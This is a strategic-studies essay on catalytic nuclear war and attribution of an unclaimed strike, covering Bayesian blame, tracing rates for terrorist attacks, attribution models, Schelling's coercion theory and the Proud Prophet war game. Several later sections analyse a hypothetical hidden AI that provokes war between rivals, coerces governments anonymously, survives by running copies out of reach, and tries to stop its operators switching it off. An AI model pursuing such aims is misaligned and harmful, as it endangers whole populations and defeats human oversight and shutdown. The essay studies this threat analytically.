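If a government values no war at 0, striking first at −60 and being struck first at −100, the critical risk is 60 per cent. Striking first is the better choice only if the government thinks an attack is likelier than that. Secure forces raise the critical risk, as they did in Baliga and Sjöström's game. The calculation doesn't depend on who was responsible for the original strike, so a frightened government may attack a country that it believes to be innocent, as in Kahn's story of the American submarine.

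The two calculations can be combined. Let S be the harm that the victim would avoid by striking first if the suspect were about to attack. Let f be the chance that a guilty suspect is about to attack again, and g the chance that an innocent suspect is about to attack because it expects to be blamed. The gain from hitting a guilty power then rises to B + fS and the cost of hitting an innocent one falls to C − gS, so the victim strikes if

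p > (C − gS) / (B + C + (f − g)S).

With the invented values B = 1, C = 20, f = 1/2 and g = 1/4, the threshold moves as follows.

| Harm avoided by striking first (S) | Probability of guilt needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 2 | 91% |
| 20 | 58% |
| 40 | 32% |
| 80 | 0% |

In the bottom row, the victim strikes because waiting has become too dangerous, regardless of who set off the bomb.

Secure forces keep S near the top of the table, since a first strike cannot prevent much harm if the other side's submarines would survive it. Schelling noticed that one side's secure forces also make it easier for the other side to wait. If the Russians know that the Americans can take a few minutes to check where the "mischief" came from, they have less reason to fear a hasty American attack. In the table's terms, one side's secure forces reduce S for that side and g for the other. Ellsberg accordingly preferred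 weapons that could survive an attack well, such as Polaris submarines, to exposed missiles in Europe, which would have added to the Soviet fear of being struck first without doing much for American security.

The chances f and g can also grow during the crisis. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined how a modest initial risk can multiply as each side comes to fear the other's fear. Some ways of waiting also cannot be sustained. Schelling's book *Arms and Influence*, excerpted in Isegoria's blog post *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it can win* (2026), gives the example of bombers that take off on warning. If recalled, they land with little fuel and tired crews, less ready than before they took off. Nor can people stay in shelters indefinitely. A government whose readiness is running out may feel it cannot wait for an investigation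 to finish.

### Whether a small strike points away from the rival

Leaders would find it easier to hold back if the attack itself gave them reason to doubt the rival's guilt. In his 1962 memorandum, Cary thought it soon would, since a superpower would be foolish to alert its enemy with one or two bombs. Brodie argued in 1965 that the scale of an opponent's preparations and attack would make its intentions fairly obvious, and that leaders could usually tell an accidental outbreak from a deliberate one. A lone explosion looks unlike the start of a major war if no rockets are being fuelled and no fleets have left port.

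This inference assumes that rivals attack with everything or not at all, which was a common belief. According to Brodie, Americans had until recently taken for granted that any open fighting with the Soviet Union would turn almost at once into general war, and Soviet leaders apparently still did. But strategists were already considering limited nuclear use. Pool described a side that is losing a conventional war and fires "a few sample tactical nuclear weapons" to get better terms, and Brodie himself argued that limited use was at least as likely to check a war as to widen it.

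The idea became American policy in January 1974, when President Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242. In it, he ordered the military to prepare limited nuclear options, which were plans to use a few weapons for a restricted purpose in the hope of ending a war early and with as little violence as possible. From then on, Soviet leaders had good reason to think that a small nuclear attack might be American.

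American leaders have since come to believe something similar about Russia. Western analysts have argued for years over whether Moscow really plans to end a losing war this way, a policy they call "escalate to de-escalate". Sceptics reply that no published Russian doctrine lays out such a plan. That is also true of the doctrine Putin approved in November 2024, but it did loosen the stated conditions for nuclear use. The 2020 version allowed nuclear weapons against a conventional attack that threatened the very existence of the state, while the newer one refers to a critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. According to a study from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, any rational nuclear-armed adversary that fears losing to the United States will choose a limited nuclear attack over defeat. Even if the sceptics are right about Moscow's plans,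 a president who has read such studies will find a small Russian strike believable.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this matters. The figures here are only illustrative. Suppose there has been a nuclear attack. Before considering what kind of attack it was, officials put the chance that the main rival did it at 0.70, a third state or a group at 0.25, and an attacker nobody suspects, such as a hidden AI, at 0.05. They then estimate how likely an attack by each would be to be small and unclaimed. They put this at 0.5 for the third state or group and for the unsuspected attacker, but at 0.02 for the rival, because they hold to the belief of 1962.

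Multiplying each starting probability by the matching likelihood gives 0.014 for the rival, 0.125 for the third party and 0.025 for the unsuspected author, a total of 0.164. The rival's share is 0.014/0.164, or about 9 per cent. Officials who first thought the rival was probably guilty now think it is probably innocent, only because the attack was small and nobody claimed it.

Now suppose they have learned about limited nuclear options and raise the rival's figure from 0.02 to 0.30. The rival's product becomes 0.21 and the total becomes 0.36, so the rival's share rises to about 58 per cent.

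| Suspect | Before considering the kind of attack | If rivals attack all-out or not at all | If rivals may strike in a limited way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rival | 70% | 9% | 58% |
| Third state or group | 25% | 76% | 35% |
| Unsuspected author | 5% | 15% | 7% |

The explosion is the same in the last two columns. The doctrine of limited use removes most of the protection that the attack's small size gave an innocent rival. It also halves the suspicion on the attack's unsuspected author. As Baliga and colleagues describe, when one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, the others become less suspect and can hide behind it.

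The figure of 0.30 may well be too high. A state that uses a limited strike to win a concession normally wants its opponent to know who is making the demand, so limited nuclear options make a small attack by the rival more believable but do little to make an unclaimed one more believable. If officials allow for this and use 0.10, the rival's share is 32 per cent. A severe crisis raises that share by making officials more suspicious of the rival from the start. If they had begun 95 per cent sure that the rival was behind any attack, with the remaining suspicion split as before, they would still be 92 per cent sure using 0.30, which is close to the level at which retaliation starts to look justified.

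With the original starting figures, though, the size and anonymity of the attack could never justify retaliation under the 95 per cent rule. Even if any attack by the rival were certain to take this form, the probability that the rival was guilty would reach only 82 per cent. A leader with secure forces would therefore hold back under either belief. A leader who could avoid a harm of 20 by striking first would retaliate, because the threshold in that case is just under 58 per cent. The same leader in 1962, thinking the rival 9 per cent likely to be guilty, would have waited.

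To go from 58 to 95 per cent confidence that the rival was guilty, a government would need further evidence about fourteen times as likely to turn up if the rival were guilty as if someone else were.

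## The view that the culprit would be identified

Investigators may well be able to find evidence that strong. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press concluded that a government could not remain anonymous if it gave a terrorist group a nuclear weapon to use against an enemy. Fear of such a handover was a core justification for the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and a decade later it featured in arguments for attacking Iran.

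The plot makes sense only if the leader behind it expects to stay anonymous. As Lieber and Press (2013) explain in *The Sham of All Fears*, a leader who did not mind retaliation would attack with his own forces. He would use outsiders only if he expected them to hide his part in it. Kahn's ambitious third power also needs anonymity, and it needs the victim to blame somebody else.

Lieber and Press divide the investigation into two steps, tracing the attack to a group and then tracing the group to the government behind it. Nobody has ever carried out a nuclear terrorist attack, so they used data on conventional attacks for the first step. The data covered more than 18,000 attacks worldwide between 1998 and 2008, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's afraid of nuclear terrorism?* (2013). The overall rate in the table comes from a review of their article, Leah (2013), *Article Review 25*,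 and the rate for the smallest attacks comes from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013).

| Attacks | Share traced to a perpetrator |
|---|---|
| Fewer than five deaths | 40% |
| All attacks | 40–45%, depending on how one codes them |
| More than 100 deaths | 73% |
| Ten or more deaths, in the United States or a major ally | 97% (36 of 37) |

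The identification rate rises with the death toll because governments search harder when more people have died. Lieber and Press, in the International Security policy brief *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, attribute the 97 per cent rate to intercepted phone calls, computer surveillance, informants, routine police work and tips from allies. They expect an unprecedented effort to find the culprit after a nuclear attack. Laboratory analysis of the bomb would help, but they do not rely on it.

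They also expect other governments to help, including hostile ones that want to clear their names, as Iran and Pakistan did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. An innocent rival could support its denial by giving the victim intelligence to check, which would be much riskier for a guilty government. But the rival might have to reveal military secrets to an enemy whose forces are on alert.

For the second step, they reason that a leader would give a nuclear weapon only to a group that he had worked with for years and that had shown it could keep secrets. Iran would not stake its survival on a group based in Pakistan. But few groups are that close to any government, and most of those have only one or two sponsors. Of the six states that sponsored terrorists, only Pakistan had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. (In 2017, after they wrote, the United States put North Korea back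 on its official list of sponsors.) Once investigators knew the group, they would have very few governments to consider.

Lieber and Press infer that leaders who understand this will be as reluctant to give a bomb to terrorists as to use it themselves. Leah notes that some Americans worried in the 1960s that communists backed by Beijing might smuggle in a nuclear device. The conclusion then was that fear of a devastating reply would stop China. Lieber and Press's inference does not require very high tracing rates. If a 1 per cent risk can be enough to stop a state, as in the example from Aambø's model, the 40 per cent tracing rate for the smallest attacks would be ample.

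An innocent rival needs much more than that. It needs the victim to avoid settling on the wrong culprit, even for a few days.

### How far the terrorism figures apply

The sample is small. If investigators identified the culprit in 36 of 37 attacks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 86 per cent to nearly 100. The sample also covers only attacks on the United States and its major allies. The first victim in a catalytic war might be Russia or China, for which the worldwide rate of 73 per cent is probably a better guide.

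Many terrorists want credit, and a group that announces itself is easy to trace. A reader of *The Sham of All Fears* asked how many of the attributions relied on such admissions. This matters because an attacker hoping to start a war between two other powers would keep quiet. If, hypothetically, 27 of the 37 attackers had claimed responsibility, investigators would have identified nine of the ten silent ones, which is compatible with a true identification rate for silent attackers as low as 55 per cent. Press pointed out, however, that the United States had firmly attributed the September 2001 attacks, the deadliest in the set, to al-Qaeda well before the group took credit, though this is a single case.

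It is less clear whether the absence of nuclear cases strengthens or weakens the argument. An explosion would destroy evidence near the bomb, but not phone records or informants. Leah agrees with Lieber and Press that a nuclear attack would probably be easier to trace, since conventional weapons come from many sources and nuclear ones from few. She adds that this assumes the material came from a state rather than an individual such as A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation accepts that a deliberate handover is very unlikely and worries more about theft. If a group stole its material, the second step would lead investigators to a government whose only fault was failing to guard it well.

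Lieber and Press reply that a guilty government could not save itself by claiming that the bomb was stolen. Press imagines an Iranian official proposing to bomb Israel through Hezbollah and then blame a rogue commander, and predicts that his superiors would hang him. In their article, Lieber and Press ask whether "lingering doubts about sponsorship" would stop Israel from hitting Tehran after such an attack. This is persuasive as an argument about deterrence, but a government that had truly lost a bomb to thieves would tell the same story as a guilty one, and the victim would presumably be no more likely to believe it. In their account, deterrence works because the victim would retaliate despite doubts, and a third party would exploit that readiness. Such readiness is also hard to reconcile with the 95 per cent certainty that a cautious leader would demand.

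When asked about semi-independent services inside a state, such as Pakistan's military intelligence agency, Press acknowledged that a bomb might reach a rogue commander if a regime collapsed, but said that he and Lieber had assessed only intentional transfers. A hidden AI acting from inside a government or a company would be closer to the rogue commander than to anything they studied.

The rates show how often investigators found the culprit, but not how long they took. The prospect of being punished a year late is little comfort to a dictator weighing an attack, but an investigation that reaches the truth after the reprisal is useless to an innocent rival. In 1998, while Washington was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, somebody broke into American military computers by way of Abu Dhabi. According to Baliga and colleagues, the Department of Defense at first blamed Iraq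 and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel, and a database would count the case as solved even though Iraq had been blamed first.

How much time leaders would have to decide on a response depends on their forces. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* says that American nuclear forces can withstand an initial attack, and that in the most plausible scenarios a president would have time for full deliberation. If that holds in a real crisis, the investigators Lieber and Press describe would have at least days to work, although the time laboratory analysis takes does not depend on how long leaders can wait.

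### The threat to hold suppliers accountable

The idea of deterring attacks by exposing their sponsors predates 2013. Issues in Science and Technology's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* had argued that the old threat of massive retaliation would work again if the United States could trace a terrorist bomb to the state that supplied the material, and let its enemies know it could. Matthew Phillips (2007) was more doubtful. In *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* he warned policymakers against relying heavily on such tracing to support retaliation. He still favoured developing the best possible tracing tools, because the government would need them after an attack. He also favoured a declared policy that was broad in scope and vague about what the United States would do.

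American policy has been similar. According to the Department of Energy's summary of the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the government promised to "hold fully accountable any state" or group that "supports or enables" terrorists' attempts to acquire or use a nuclear device. The Department of Defense added that adversaries must recognise the United States can identify them.

The 2022 review is narrower. It promises to hold North Korea's regime responsible for any transfer of nuclear weapons technology, material or expertise to anyone. For other states, it says only that nuclear forensics provides "the scientific basis to hold such states accountable" if they facilitate nuclear terrorism, and it asks for more money for that work. No later posture review has replaced this wording. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) reports that the Pentagon decided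 this year to conduct a less formal "nuclear strategy review" instead. HSToday's *White House Releases 2026 Counterterrorism Strategy* (2026) reports that the White House's May 2026 strategy calls keeping such weapons from terrorists a "no-fail mission", but that concerns prevention.

Neither review's promise specifies how sure Washington must be, or whether accountability means bombing, sanctions or a trial. "Enables" might even cover carelessness, and some people think it should. Decker (2006), in *Who Pays When the Bomb Goes Off?*, argued that states must be held accountable for their nuclear material because otherwise they have little incentive to prevent theft and illicit sales, and she complained that "basically nothing" had happened to Pakistan over Khan. The Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* warns that governments under threat of punishment may be less willing to cooperate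 in securing their material. They might also be slow to report a theft, and after an explosion that report could be the most useful evidence available.

A policy of punishing suppliers has a further problem in the case of a catalytic strike. It directs punishment at the country that made the weapon or its material, but the victim needs to know who decided on the strike. If a third party used a stolen Russian weapon, the policy would punish Russia.

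### A victim with several suspects

Baliga and colleagues model both when a victim should retaliate and how potential attackers behave, knowing how the victim will decide. Chance gives at most one of several potential attackers an opportunity to strike, and that attacker weighs its gain from striking against the added risk of punishment. The victim then receives a signal, meaning everything its investigators learn, and chooses whom to punish, if anyone. The signal may indicate an attack that never happened, miss a real one, or point to the wrong attacker. Nobody would miss a nuclear explosion in a city, so the main concern here is blaming the wrong attacker.

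The victim's confidence about who attacked depends on the evidence and on what it already thinks of each suspect. Suppose it suspects a rival and a smaller power, and retaliates only when it is at least 70 per cent sure who is guilty. If the smaller power attacks, the evidence points to the smaller power 60 per cent of the time. If the rival attacks, the evidence wrongly points to the smaller power 20 per cent of the time. When both are equally likely to attack and the evidence points to the smaller power, the probability that the smaller power is guilty is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75 per cent, so the victim retaliates against it.

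If the rival becomes three times as likely to attack as the smaller power, the same evidence gives a probability of 0.6/(0.6 + 3 × 0.2), or 50 per cent, that the smaller power is responsible, so the victim holds back. The smaller power can now attack with less fear, even though it is no better at hiding. If it does attack more often, evidence against the rival becomes less conclusive, which makes the rival somewhat bolder too.

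Baliga and colleagues use this to criticise the American cyber strategy of 2018 for concentrating on China and Russia. If a victim assumed that one country was behind every attack, everybody else could attack with impunity. The paper also extends the model to false flags by letting one attacker imitate others. The attacker tends to imitate countries with a reputation for aggression, as Russian military intelligence did when it disguised its attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics as North Korean. It also prefers to imitate countries whose own attacks are easy to recognise, because a victim who finds evidence pointing to such a country sees little reason to look further.

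### When better detection weakens deterrence

More information about attacks can make attacks more frequent, and Baliga and colleagues give two examples. In the first, Iran faces cyberattacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. It fails to detect a third of each country's attacks. When it detects one that looks Israeli, it is 76 per cent sure that Israel did it. When it detects one that looks Saudi, it is certain that Saudi Arabia did it. It therefore retaliates in both cases.

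Iran then improves its sensors and detects every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. A Saudi-looking attack is now Saudi only 38 per cent of the time, so Iran stops retaliating for those. Saudi Arabia then attacks whenever it can. Some of its attacks look Israeli, which lowers Iran's confidence that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli to 62 per cent, and Iran stops retaliating for those too. In the end, Israel and Saudi Arabia both attack at every opportunity and Iran never retaliates.

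In the second example, the United States learns to recognise a snippet of code that only North Korea uses. If the snippet turns up, Washington is certain that North Korea attacked. If it doesn't, officials begin to doubt evidence they used to act on, because they think a real North Korean attack would probably have contained the snippet. With the paper's numbers, the United States retaliates after the ordinary evidence one-third of the time instead of two-thirds, and North Korea attacks in a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter.

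Lieber and Press want officials to advertise American tracing abilities rather than belittle them, because modesty encourages attackers. This advice may have a limit, since a government that has told the world it can trace any bomb will have trouble explaining an explosion that it cannot trace. Doubt about tracing can also protect an innocent country, even though it emboldens a guilty one. If officials expect a rival's strike to leave a particular mark and find none, they have a reason to suspect someone else, which could do much to prevent a mistaken war.

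In the model, a victim that can bind itself in advance should generally threaten more retaliation than it would later want to carry out, but not after every kind of evidence. In one of the paper's examples, the best commitment raises the chance of retaliation after clear evidence from one-half to three-quarters and lowers it after ambiguous evidence from one-half to zero. The chance falls after ambiguous evidence because, once the threat of retaliation after clear evidence has deterred most real attacks, a larger share of the ambiguous signals are false alarms. A declared policy of holding "any state" accountable does not distinguish, at least publicly, between clear and ambiguous evidence.

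### An attacker without fear, or without a name

All of this deters only attackers that retaliation would hurt. In the model, the added risk of punishment cannot exceed 100 per cent, so an attacker that would gain more from a strike than it could lose through retaliation will strike even if certain to be caught. A hidden AI that could outlive its operators' country might be in that position. Baliga and colleagues advise a victim to aim its extra threats at the attackers it can most easily deter, which would not include such an AI. Identifying the culprit would still be worthwhile because it would clear the rival.

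An attacker that no government has considered has a separate advantage, because no government has directed its threats at it. Deterrence needs "an identified deterree", as an article in MIT Technology Review puts it. Investigators would also have trouble with the second step, because phone intercepts and informants work on human plotters, who talk to each other and have histories with their sponsors. An AI might leave quite different records, which investigators would have to think of looking for.

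A good investigation can make matters worse if the list of suspects is incomplete. In the earlier example of a small, unclaimed strike, officials who knew about limited nuclear options thought the rival 58 per cent likely to be guilty, a third state or group 35 per cent, and an unsuspected attacker 7 per cent. If investigators did everything that Lieber and Press expect and cleared every third state and group, the rival's probability of guilt would rise to 89 per cent, and a leader who insisted on 95 per cent would still wait. If the officials had never allowed for an unsuspected attacker, the rival would be the only suspect left and its probability would be 100 per cent. A token allowance would not keep the rival below the leader's threshold either. If the rival started at 58 per cent, the unsuspected attacker would need to start at a little over 3 per cent (58/(58 + 3) is almost exactly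 95 per cent).

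## The view that the strike would be read as a message

The victim's leaders may ask what the attacker wants, as well as who attacked them. A single weapon cannot disarm a great power, so they could reasonably suspect that the attacker meant to change their behaviour. They would then treat the strike as a bargaining signal, a limited use of force that threatens more unless the victim gives something up.

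### How a limited strike is supposed to coerce

The standard account comes from Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966). Its first chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, separates brute force, which takes or destroys something directly, from coercion, which makes an opponent hand it over. Hurting people helps the attacker only if the victim changes course to avoid more pain, so the damage already done matters mainly as proof of what the attacker can and will do next. In March 1847, for example, American guns bombarded Vera Cruz until it surrendered, so when the Americans took Mexico City that September, they did not need to tell the Mexican government what they could do there.

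A limited nuclear strike is meant to work the same way. It leaves far more standing than it destroys, which gives the victim a reason to settle while it still has cities to save. It also shows resolve, because a state that fires even one nuclear weapon at a nuclear power risks a reply that could destroy it. Elsewhere in the book, Schelling treated the use of a few weapons mainly as a way to raise the risk of general war for both sides until one of them gave in. The limited nuclear options that Nixon ordered in 1974 were based on similar hopes.

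Critics find the idea perverse. *Getting a Message Out* (2024), a post on the American politics blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, objects that diplomacy, with words, conveys messages much better than nuclear weapons do. Schelling would answer that words alone rarely commit a country to anything. In his scheme, the explosion makes the threat believable and words explain what it is about, but an unclaimed strike comes without that explanation.

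The victim has to know four things before it gives in: who is coercing it, what they want, that they can do more harm, and that giving in will stop them. People tend to forget the last of these, but a victim who expects to die whatever he does has no reason to obey. Schelling wrote in 1960 that a threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy only if it comes with an implicit promise to spare him if he complies.

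An attacker will find it harder to convey all this when it wants the victim to act than when it wants the victim to refrain. In *The Art of Commitment*, the book's second chapter, Schelling coined the word "compellence" for threats that demand action, as opposed to deterrence. A tripwire on a border shows which line nobody may cross, and it can stay in place indefinitely. A compellent threat needs a deadline and a definite demand, since "go back" leaves open how far. The attacker must also start something that it can stop. Kennedy's blockade of Cuba in 1962 met these standards well. Soviet leaders knew who was blockading the island and why, and they could remove the missiles quickly. The Americans could roughly verify the removal, and Kennedy could then call off his ships.

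An explosion is over in an instant, so the attacker cannot sustain it until the victim yields. Schelling remarked that threatening to throw a large bomb unless somebody moves works badly, because nobody believes the threat until the bomb has gone off, and by then the damage is done. The attacker can overcome this problem only by having another bomb or by making the victim think there is one.

### What the victim of an unclaimed strike does not know

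If nobody claims the strike, the victim does not know who sent the signal. It could still respond to an anonymous demand if the sender proved that it carried out the attack. A kidnapper can similarly collect a ransom anonymously if he proves that he holds the hostage. But when nobody makes a demand, the victim does not know what to concede or by when.

The explosion shows that the attacker had at least one weapon, which gives the victim some idea of whether more can follow. Leaders know roughly what arsenal a nuclear state has, but an unknown attacker may have used everything it had. They know even less about whether a concession would end the danger, because nobody has offered to stop and they have no past dealings to judge an offer by.

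An unclaimed strike also shows less resolve, because an attacker that expects to stay hidden accepts much less risk of destruction than one that admits to the strike. The victim learns that the attacker will kill when it feels fairly safe, but not how it would behave under threat. However, an attacker that stays hidden also needs less resolve to strike again, so a threat to repeat the attack could be quite believable once somebody makes it.

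The victim of a strike cannot be sure that anybody is trying to bargain. Schelling warned that violence is often wanton, and that the same killing can serve different purposes. When the Germans killed French soldiers at Verdun, they were using brute force if they wanted to remove a military obstacle, but coercion if they wanted to make the loss of sons and husbands unbearable to France. A lone nuclear explosion could likewise be an accident, an act of revenge or an attempt to start a catalytic war.

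### A message from the rival or from a stranger

Leaders who take the strike as a message may still think their rival sent it. They would then be blaming the rival, although this may lead to bargaining instead of war. Or they may think an unknown party is trying to coerce them.

| What the victim needs to know | If it thinks the rival sent the message | If it thinks an unknown party did |
|---|---|---|
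| Who sent it | The rival, which denies it | Nobody it can name |
| What the sender wants | It guesses from the current quarrel | It has to wait for a demand |
| Whether more can follow | Yes, from a known arsenal | Uncertain |
| Whether giving in will stop it | Depends on trust in the rival | No basis for judging |

Leaders would find it easier to imagine the rival as the sender, because they could infer most of the missing message from what they already know about it. In a war over Taiwan, American leaders could guess without a written demand that Beijing wanted them to withdraw. A Chinese denial might not do much to change their minds. Schelling described how countries test each other's commitments with probes that they can disown, calling a trespass accidental or unauthorised if they meet resistance. He had in mind overflights and the stopping of convoys, and a state would be reckless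 to try this with a nuclear weapon, but a frightened official might still see the resemblance.

The victim might then give way to the rival, perhaps by pulling back its fleet. The rival would gain something it had not used a strike to demand, while the real attacker would gain nothing and might strike again. After a second explosion, the victim would probably conclude that the rival had taken the concession and broken its word. Bargaining would look hopeless, and the case for war would be stronger than after the first explosion. The victim might instead respond to the supposed message with a limited strike of its own.

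If leaders think an unknown party sent the message, they have nobody to pay or retaliate against. They would search for the sender, guard against another attack and wait for a demand. An innocent rival is much safer in this situation, but that may not last. If weeks pass without a demand, suspicion could return to the rival, because a blackmailer who never asks for anything is hard to explain.

### The choice between coercing and hiding

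To coerce a government with a strike, a hidden AI would have to convince officials that it was responsible, which would give up the secrecy that kept it safe. Officials could then look for the system and try to cut off the computers it runs on. Schelling observed that a driver cannot scare an unmanned vehicle into giving way by threatening to damage it. If officials thought the same about an AI, they would have little reason to threaten it and would prefer to disable it by force. An AI that could survive discovery, for instance because copies of it ran in places the government could not reach, would have less need to hide, and the government would have more reason to negotiate with it.

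Mistaken blame helps an AI that wants its enemies to fight each other, but it thwarts one that wants a concession. In an intermediate case, the AI wants something that governments would do anyway out of fear of a rival, such as giving AI systems a larger part in their defences. The victim would then give the AI what it wanted in reaction to the rival, without any bargaining, though the AI would be risking a war that destroyed its own hardware.

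A system that does have to make a demand could do so anonymously, as a blackmailer would, without revealing that it is an AI. Leaders might then understand that somebody was coercing them but think it was a group of people, which would make both the rival and the AI safer.

Anonymity would make the AI's promises nearly worthless, though, since a nameless party has no reputation to lose. Schelling thought the assurance behind a compellent threat was hard to demonstrate in advance, except perhaps through a long record of keeping one's word. Demands that take years to meet are even harder to enforce. If the AI wanted its operators to leave it running, a promise they made during the crisis would be of little use once the danger had passed, so the AI would need a pledge, a hostage or the means to repeat its threat. Its demand could also expose it, because the more precisely it identified the system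 to be left running, the easier it would be to guess who was making the demand.

An AI can't deter its operators from switching it off while it stays hidden, because they would have to know about the threat before they acted. Deterrence might otherwise be simpler than making them do something new, since "leave me alone" is a clear demand with no deadline, and operators can comply without anyone noticing.

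### Claiming the strike at once, later or never

An invented example shows roughly how confident the victim would have to be that the claimant carried out the first strike. Suppose the victim would lose 100 from a second strike and 20 from making the concession. It puts the chance of a second strike at 50 per cent if it refuses the real attacker and 10 per cent if it gives in. Giving in to the real attacker then reduces the expected loss from a second strike by (0.5 − 0.1) × 100, or 40, which is more than the 20 lost by conceding. Giving in to an impostor does not reduce it. If q is the probability that the claimant carried out the first strike, the expected reduction is 40q, so the victim should give in only if q is above one half.

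The attacker's assurance that it won't strike again matters just as much. If the victim thinks giving in would lower the chance of a second strike by only 15 percentage points, to 35 per cent, it should refuse even if it fully believes the claim of responsibility.

A bare claim of responsibility would leave the claimant's probability of guilt far below one half, because anyone can send one, including pranksters, groups that want fame, and a guilty rival that wants to blame an imaginary culprit. In the earlier illustration, officials who knew about limited nuclear options put the main rival at 58 per cent and an attacker nobody suspected at 7 per cent. Suppose a previously unsuspected party then claims the strike, and the chance of receiving such a message was 80 per cent if such a party did it and 40 per cent if not. The claimant's probability of guilt rises to 13 per cent (0.056/0.428),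 and the rival's falls only to 54 per cent.

The message would need to contain something about thirteen times as likely to come from the real attacker as from an impostor to raise the claimant's probability of being responsible to one half. The rival's probability would then fall to 31 per cent. Details that investigators had kept from the public might be enough, as might a warning received before the explosion. The Provisional IRA gave recognised code words with its telephoned bomb warnings, and the police took them seriously because earlier warnings with code words had been followed by real bombs. An attacker using a nuclear weapon for the first time has no such history. Proof that it carried out the first strike would also not show that it was capable of another.

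An immediate claim has the best chance of reaching leaders before they settle on a culprit, so it would do the most to advance the AI's demand and protect an innocent rival. But it would have to compete with many false claims, and the search for the sender would start on the first day. If the attacker waited, it could see how the victim reacted before deciding whether to reveal itself, but the victim might retaliate in the meantime. Details of the attack would also leak, and impostors could repeat them. Leaders who had already accused the rival would be suspicious of a late confession that cleared it. An attacker that never claimed the strike could not coerce the victim unless the victim somehow guessed both the sender and the demand.

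The attacker would also have to decide whether to make its claim publicly. As Schelling pointed out, doing what a compellent threat demands looks like submission, so complying hurts leaders politically, in addition to the loss from the concession itself. When the United States began bombing North Vietnam in early 1965, critics complained that President Johnson had not made his aims clear. Schelling suggested that vague or private demands might be less embarrassing to meet. If publicity raised the victim's loss from conceding in the example from 20 to 45, the victim should refuse even if it were certain who was asking. A private message would avoid that added loss, but the public and any government that had not seen it could go on blaming the rival.

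### Proud Prophet

All of this assumes that a limited strike can work as a signal when everybody knows who fired. The best-known test of that assumption is Proud Prophet, the American war game of 1983 in which a low-yield strike was followed by massive retaliation. Jones (2026), a fellow of the US Army War College, gives a fuller account than most. Schelling supplied the idea and directed the umpires. The fighting phase began on 13 June and involved several hundred participants in twelve days of round-the-clock play, spread over seven weeks. The defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General John Vessey, made the final American decisions through stand-ins to hide their involvement from the players. The American team followed NATO doctrine and a modified version of the real plan for nuclear war. American officials and analysts played the Soviet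 side, using Soviet war plans as American experts understood them.

The game opened with a covert biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital, and NATO took four days to determine that the Soviets were responsible. Because umpires controlled what the players could learn, the delay does not indicate how long a real investigation would take. The Soviet side then invaded. When its forces began to break through, Weinberger ordered a limited strike with low-yield nuclear artillery shells.

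The Soviet team replied in kind and the front stabilised, but both sides went on to use larger weapons, hitting ports, bridges and eventually strategic military targets. They used a hotline to explain their actions, but neither trusted the other's explanations. With Western Europe and Poland in ruins, Weinberger ordered the last stage of NATO doctrine, a massive strike that included cities, and the game ended with half a billion dead.

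From the start, the players knew three of the four things that a victim needs to know: who had fired, that the Americans wanted the Soviet side to halt its advance, and that more weapons were available. They had no reason to believe the fourth, that the other side would stop. According to the official report on the game, which Jones quotes, signals that seem clear to the sender are "hard for the other side to understand, even in a game". A hidden AI would have no hotline and no established identity, so its signals would presumably be even harder to understand.

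The game is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The Pentagon has released the official report only with heavy redactions, and the findings are missing. Public accounts therefore rely mainly on Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, Phillip Karber, who helped to create it, and an article by the journalist William Langewiesche. Jones's retelling is also unclear about how the signal failed. He describes the Soviet side answering the first shells in kind and the Americans ordering the final step, which suggests gradual escalation. But he also cites Karber's view that the Soviets met limited strikes with massive retaliation, which suggests that the signal failed outright.

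The players' instructions may have produced part of the result. The Soviet team's written principles were to treat compromises as the basis for new demands and to use truces for regrouping. Assurances from an opponent that follows such rules don't deserve much trust, and the rules came from American beliefs about the Soviet Union. The American team was testing a doctrine whose last stage was general nuclear war. However, Jones reports that games in 2004 and 2018 had similar outcomes, so the result was not unique to this game.

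Five months after the fighting phase of Proud Prophet began, NATO rehearsed its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. In the scenario, which the National Security Archive has published, a limited nuclear strike also failed to stop the attackers. NATO's commander asked for a further strike late on 9 November, received approval the next afternoon and carried it out on the morning of the 11th, according to Unredacted's *The Able Archer 83 War Scare* (2013). The scenario is weak evidence of how real leaders would respond, because planners wrote it to practise releasing weapons. Meanwhile, some people in the Soviet Union were readying real nuclear forces in case the West was about to strike first.

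## What nuclear forensics can establish, and how fast

When a limited strike doesn't make clear who launched it, the victim's leaders have to work out from physical evidence who attacked them. Nuclear forensics can identify what kind of device exploded and often where its material came from. The evidence arrives at different times, from before the explosion to months afterwards. The findings most relevant to blame come late, and they may not identify the attacker, because they concern the weapon, which may have left its owner's control.

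### Tracing the delivery

A ballistic missile is the easiest means of delivery to trace because sensors can detect it before its warhead lands. Its engines burn for several minutes, and infrared satellites can detect the hot exhaust soon after launch. Radars track the missile or its warhead later in the flight. Once the engines stop, the warhead follows a predictable path, which computers can project forward to the target and back to the launch area. If the missile was launched from a known missile field in Russia or China, American officials would know within minutes whose it was.

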